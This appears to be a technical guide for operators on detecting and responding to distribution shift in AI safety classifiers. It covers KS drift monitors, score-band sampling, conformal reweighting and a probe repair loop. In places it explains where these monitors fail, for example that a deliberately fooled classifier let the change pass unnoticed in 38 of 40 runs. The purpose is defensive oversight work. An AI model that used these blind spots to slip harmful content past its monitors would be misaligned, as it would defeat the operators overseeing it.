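Suppose a classifier flags every harmful prompt and 2% of harmless ones, and harmful prompts rise from 1% to 25% of traffic. The share of inputs below the cut-off falls from 97.0% to 73.5%, so D is at least about 0.235, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.187 raises an alarm. The classifier still works as well as before, and its overall error rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5% because harmless prompts, the only ones it gets wrong, make up a smaller share of traffic. The operator may want to know about the surge, but retraining the classifier would not help.

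*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tabular data, including credit default and hospital readmission records. On four datasets, the models' accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the study's threshold for a harmful drop. Five standard shift detectors still distinguished the original data from the shifted data with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.9. These four datasets were selected from seven without a harmful drop, so they show that such alarms happen but not how often.

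The opposite case is more dangerous. If the new harmful prompts had scored like harmless ones, D would have stayed near zero while the classifier missed all of them. In the test on a deliberately fooled classifier, Leong's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

Most real changes fall between these extremes. The table shows what happens at the cut-off when a new kind of harmful prompt makes up 30% of traffic and the classifier flags 2% of everything else.

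| New harmful prompts caught | Gap at the cut-off | Missed harms, as a share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.26 | 3% |
| 65% | 0.19 | 10.5% |
| 40% | 0.11 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.02 | 27% |

The gap at the cut-off shrinks as the harm grows. The KS statistic D can be larger than that gap, for example when missed prompts score 0.3 and ordinary ones score 0.02. But D gives little warning if the classifier is confidently wrong about the new prompts.

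A second classifier can cover part of this blind spot. Leong collected 49 harmful prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe after an attack, and compared its scores with those of other classifiers. The difference in scores exceeded a set limit for 37 of the 49 prompts when the second classifier was Llama Guard 3, and for 46 when it was Text-Moderation. Leong chose the limit so that about 5% of clean inputs would also exceed it, which would be 50,000 a day on a service that receives a million clean inputs. Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing inputs to label than for blocking them.

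### Changes within one category of harm

A single score can also hide a change in one type of harm. Suppose self-harm prompts rise from 1% to 4% of traffic while malware requests fall from 4% to 1%. If the classifier scores both types alike, the overall score distribution stays the same. But if it misses self-harm prompts more often than malware requests, it now misses more harm overall. Leong acknowledges this limitation, which applies to all four classifiers in the experiments because each produces one score.

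A change in one category can fail to trigger an alarm based on an overall measure, as Xin and colleagues found in real reader comments from different periods. Their overall measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. It reached only 0.0775, too low to trigger their system. But the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, which triggered a separate monitor for that category, and their estimate of the risk of missing toxic comments rose by 1.2 points. Which monitor was triggered depends partly on where they set each threshold.

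Some classifiers already provide a score for each category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, suggests using these scores for logging and human-review queues. An operator could also run a separate KS monitor on each category's scores, with stricter thresholds to allow for the extra tests. Even then, a window of 100 is far too small to detect a rise of three percentage points, so rare categories need longer windows or a CUSUM.

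### Check the software first

Published methods offer little guidance on what to do after an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews three recent methods for separating harmful shifts from harmless ones and finds that none includes a procedure for responding. A sensible order is to check the software, see which way the scores moved, label a sample, and then decide what to change.

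The software is the first thing to check, because checking it is quick and a software fault can look like a change in traffic. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares a model's inputs. Both can produce the same shift, but only a fault calls for a software repair. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

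A new version of the classifier can also shift the scores. In September 2024, OpenAI released a moderation model based on GPT-4o and, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, calibrated its scores to reflect how likely the content was to match each category. An operator who switched to this model but kept reference scores from the old one could get an alarm on the first day, even with identical traffic.

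To test for such changes, an operator can store a few hundred texts with their original scores and send them through the whole system again after an alarm. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, something other than the traffic has changed. If a new version caused the change, the operator should rebuild the reference with that version and recalibrate the threshold.

Leong found that a tight length limit can stop a reasoning model from returning valid scores when it is used as a safety judge. These models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and operators often limit the total length of both to save money. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts when limited to 16 tokens (fragments of words), but each returned at least 99 when limited to 500.

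Leong's program recorded the empty replies as 1.0, which would trigger a KS alarm almost immediately. Recording them as 0 would be worse because the application would pass every harmful prompt and D would hardly change, since o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro already gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.000. The operator should count empty replies separately and treat them as failures.

### See which way the scores moved

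If the software has not changed, the operator can compare the cumulative curves of the window and the reference to see whether scores have risen or fallen. A rise may come from more harmful prompts or from harmless ones that look harmful, such as horror stories. A fall may mean that there are fewer harmful prompts, or that people have found ways to make them look harmless.

The direction of a shift in scores does not show which mistakes the classifier is making. A new kind of harmful prompt that scores about 0.4 can raise scores overall, but a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 misses it. The curves are more useful for choosing what to label, as described earlier.

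### Label a sample

Suppose the classifier normally misclassifies 5% of inputs. Before labeling 50 randomly chosen recent inputs, the operator decides to treat six or more misclassifications as a sign of trouble.

| True error rate | Chance of six or more errors in 50 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 20% | 95% |

*Calculated from the binomial distribution*

This small check reliably detects a fourfold increase in errors but misses a doubling more than half the time. With 200 labels and a warning at 16 or more errors, the chance of a false warning is still below 5%, and the chance of detecting a doubling rises to about 86%.

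With a window of 100, the alarm may come after only about 21 shifted inputs, so a random sample of half that window would contain about ten of them. It is better to wait for a few hundred more inputs, which takes less than a minute on a busy service, and sample from those.

The normal error rate must come from the same kind of reviewer. Sandoval and Topcu's judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, agreed with human labels on 93.0% of WildGuardMix items, so a classifier that matched the human labels perfectly would appear to make errors on 7% of those items.

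The operator should also count missed harmful prompts and wrongly blocked harmless prompts separately. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of harmful prompts and blocks 2% of harmless ones. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 50% of traffic, the classifier's overall error rate rises from 2.2% to 11%, even though its error rate on each kind of prompt hasn't changed.

The labels must come from current traffic, and published test results can't replace them. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, for example, notes that the company's tests used the datasets available when the model was released.

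### Look for rare missed harms by score band

A random sample of the inputs that the classifier passed will usually contain few harmful ones. For example, if 99,000 recent inputs scored below the cut-off and 213 of them are harmful, only about 0.2% of a random sample will be harmful on average. The operator should therefore also divide the passed inputs into score bands and sample each band separately.

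| Score | Inputs | Missed harms | Expected in 300 random labels | Expected in 100 labels per band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 90,000 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 7,000 | 35 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2,000 | 160 | 0.48 | 8 |
| Total | 99,000 | 213 | 0.65 | 8.5 |

*Invented figures for illustration*

A random sample of 300 inputs would contain no missed harmful inputs about half the time. Labeling 100 inputs from each score band takes the same number of labels and finds about 8.5 missed harmful inputs on average. To estimate the total, the operator multiplies the error rate in each band by the number of inputs in that band, then adds the results. Pooling the raw counts across bands would greatly exaggerate the problem, because high-scoring inputs make up a much larger share of the sample than of the traffic.

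This works only if missed harms are more common at higher scores, but Sandoval and Topcu found many confident errors, as did Sahoo and colleagues. In the example, if the operator labels 100 inputs from the lowest band and finds no errors, up to about 3% of that band, or 2,700 inputs, could still be harmful. The operator can search the band more efficiently by labelling inputs on which a second classifier disagrees, but also needs to label some inputs chosen at random, in case both classifiers make the same mistake.

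### Decide what to change

If the sample shows no increase in either kind of error, the operator can renew the reference as described earlier. If the classifier blocks too many harmless prompts, raising the cut-off helps but lets more harmful ones through. If it misses more harmful prompts, lowering the cut-off is a quick temporary measure, but it won't catch harmful prompts that score near zero. For those, the operator has to retrain the classifier or add another check.

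Leong recommends treating alarms as a reason to investigate, not as a trigger for automatic enforcement. If an alarm automatically lowered the cut-off, an evening surge in fiction would cause the classifier to block many harmless stories.

The labelled sample can also help with retraining. Xin and colleagues found that updating their model on high-risk and uncertain examples restored its detection of toxic comments better than updating it on a general balanced sample.

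### Adjusting the classifier without new labels

Leong also tested an automatic adjustment that starts after an alarm and needs no new labels. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single verdict with a set of plausible labels. For a safety classifier, this set can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. If it contains both or neither, the classifier abstains, and the application could send the input to a reviewer.

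The method starts with labelled examples from normal traffic, 300 in Leong's experiment. For each example, it calculates a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The score is high when the classifier was badly wrong. The method uses the 271st smallest of the 300 scores as its threshold. For a new input, the prediction set includes each label whose nonconformity score is at or below that threshold.

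Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A prompt with a safety score of 0.3 has a nonconformity score of 0.3 for "safe" and 0.7 for "unsafe", so the set contains only "safe". If the safety score is 0.5, both nonconformity scores are 0.5, so the set contains both labels and the classifier abstains.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the correct label. This procedure guarantees average coverage of at least 90% only if new inputs resemble the labelled examples. After a shift, coverage can fall sharply.

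*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) describes a standard remedy that gives each old example a weight. This weight, called the density ratio, is the frequency of that kind of input in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the old. The remedy then sets the threshold so that examples scoring at or below it carry 90% of the total weight. Pournaderi (2026) explains in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the theory assumes the relation between inputs and correct labels has not changed, so the remedy can't correct for a new content policy.

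Leong estimated the weights by training a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones. If the regression gives an old example a probability p of being new, that example's weight is p/(1 − p), which Leong limited to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old examples from new ones perfectly. It gave every old example a probability near 0 of being new, so all the weights fell to the lower limit of 0.1. Equal weights contain no information about the shift, and coverage hardly recovered.

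| Classifier | Fall in coverage on paraphrases | Regained by reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 51.5 points | 39.0 points |
| Text-Moderation | 51.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 points | 1.5 points |
| ShieldGemma | 72.5 points | 0.5 points |

The failure produced no error message, but it showed in the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the examples. A low value means that a few examples dominate, so a high value can look reassuring. Here it was 300, the maximum, which meant that all the weights were equal and the adjustment had almost no effect.

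The size of the embeddings probably contributed. Llama Guard 3 represents each text with 4,096 numbers, and Leong had only a few hundred texts. With so many numbers per text, a linear boundary can separate almost any two groups, even when they differ only by chance. Leong checked this by splitting normal texts at random into two groups. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression assigned 94% of its training texts to the right group but did no better than chance on texts it had not seen. Leong did not run this check on the two decoders.

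Reducing the embeddings to the 32 dimensions in which they varied most prevented the weights from collapsing for both decoders. Coverage on jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both decoders' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure whether coverage also recovered on other kinds of shift.

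These gains are hard to interpret because Leong's old examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful. The proportion of harmful texts therefore changed along with the wording, and the weights are not designed to correct for a change in that proportion. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifier abstained by returning both labels. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so a classifier could reach 100% coverage by abstaining on every input.

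*KMM-CP* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a small error in the estimated probability can produce a very large error in the weight when old and new data barely overlap. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that errors in estimated density ratios remove the coverage guarantee. *Weight Clipping* proposes capping large weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage. Capping addresses weights that are too large, whereas Leong's had fallen to their minimum.

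Estimating the weights from scores instead of embeddings may work better. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) found that weights based on scores gave more accurate estimates of the error rate on a set of distorted photographs. But some bias remained, and measuring it required either labels from the new data or the true density ratio of the inputs.

### Repairing the system with new labels

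Sandoval and Topcu's repair loop uses new labels. The probes described earlier also correct the classifier, because the system reverses any verdict that they rate as less than 50% likely to be right. After an alarm, the loop updates the probes and leaves the classifier unchanged:

1. Label 300 items that contain the same proportion of attack material as traffic did at the alarm, and refit the probes.
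2. Test the updated probes on another 300 labelled items.
3. Accept the update if the system catches harmful items at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below its original level, and blocks harmless ones at a rate no more than 5 points above.
4. Otherwise, add another 300 labels and try again, up to four attempts in total.
5. If every attempt fails, fine-tune the classifier itself.

In a test on 100 simulated drift episodes, the loop repaired 79 within its label budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels per episode and a maximum of 1,500. When it could use all the available data, it repaired 87.

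"Repaired" means only that the update passed the acceptance test. The updated probes caught a larger share of harmful items than the old ones in 44 of the 79 episodes, the same share in 27 and a smaller share in 8. The median change was a gain of 1.4 points. In the episodes that the loop repaired, the old probes already caught a median of 79.2% of harmful items. Sandoval and Topcu give the pass mark for only one deployment, where it was about 76%. Many of these episodes may therefore have needed no repair.

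The acceptance test is also noisy. A block of 300 items contains few harmful ones, so the measured share of harmful items caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points, about as large as the tolerance. In one episode, the probes failed every test, even after 3,720 labels. Sandoval and Topcu then fine-tuned the classifier on 480 labelled items. The fine-tuned classifier caught 6.3 percentage points more of the harmful items, but it also blocked more harmless ones and exceeded the limit for those in four of five runs. With refitted probes, it passed in all five runs on a larger set of 2,820 items. The original classifier with refitted probes also passed on that set, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

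The loop's advantage over Leong's reweighting is that each update must pass a test on labelled data. However, the evidence comes from one classifier and one dataset, and Sandoval and Topcu introduced the attacks on a fixed schedule. Like their monitor, the loop needs access to the classifier's internal state.

A loop that collects labels only after an alarm provides no information about failures that don't raise one. In the two sequences where the last attack campaign raised no alarm, the loop collected no labels and so could not have shown whether the campaign was harmless. An operator can reduce this risk by labelling a sample regularly, even when there is no alarm. Labelling 300 inputs a week, spread across score bands, would cost half as much per week as the median repair.
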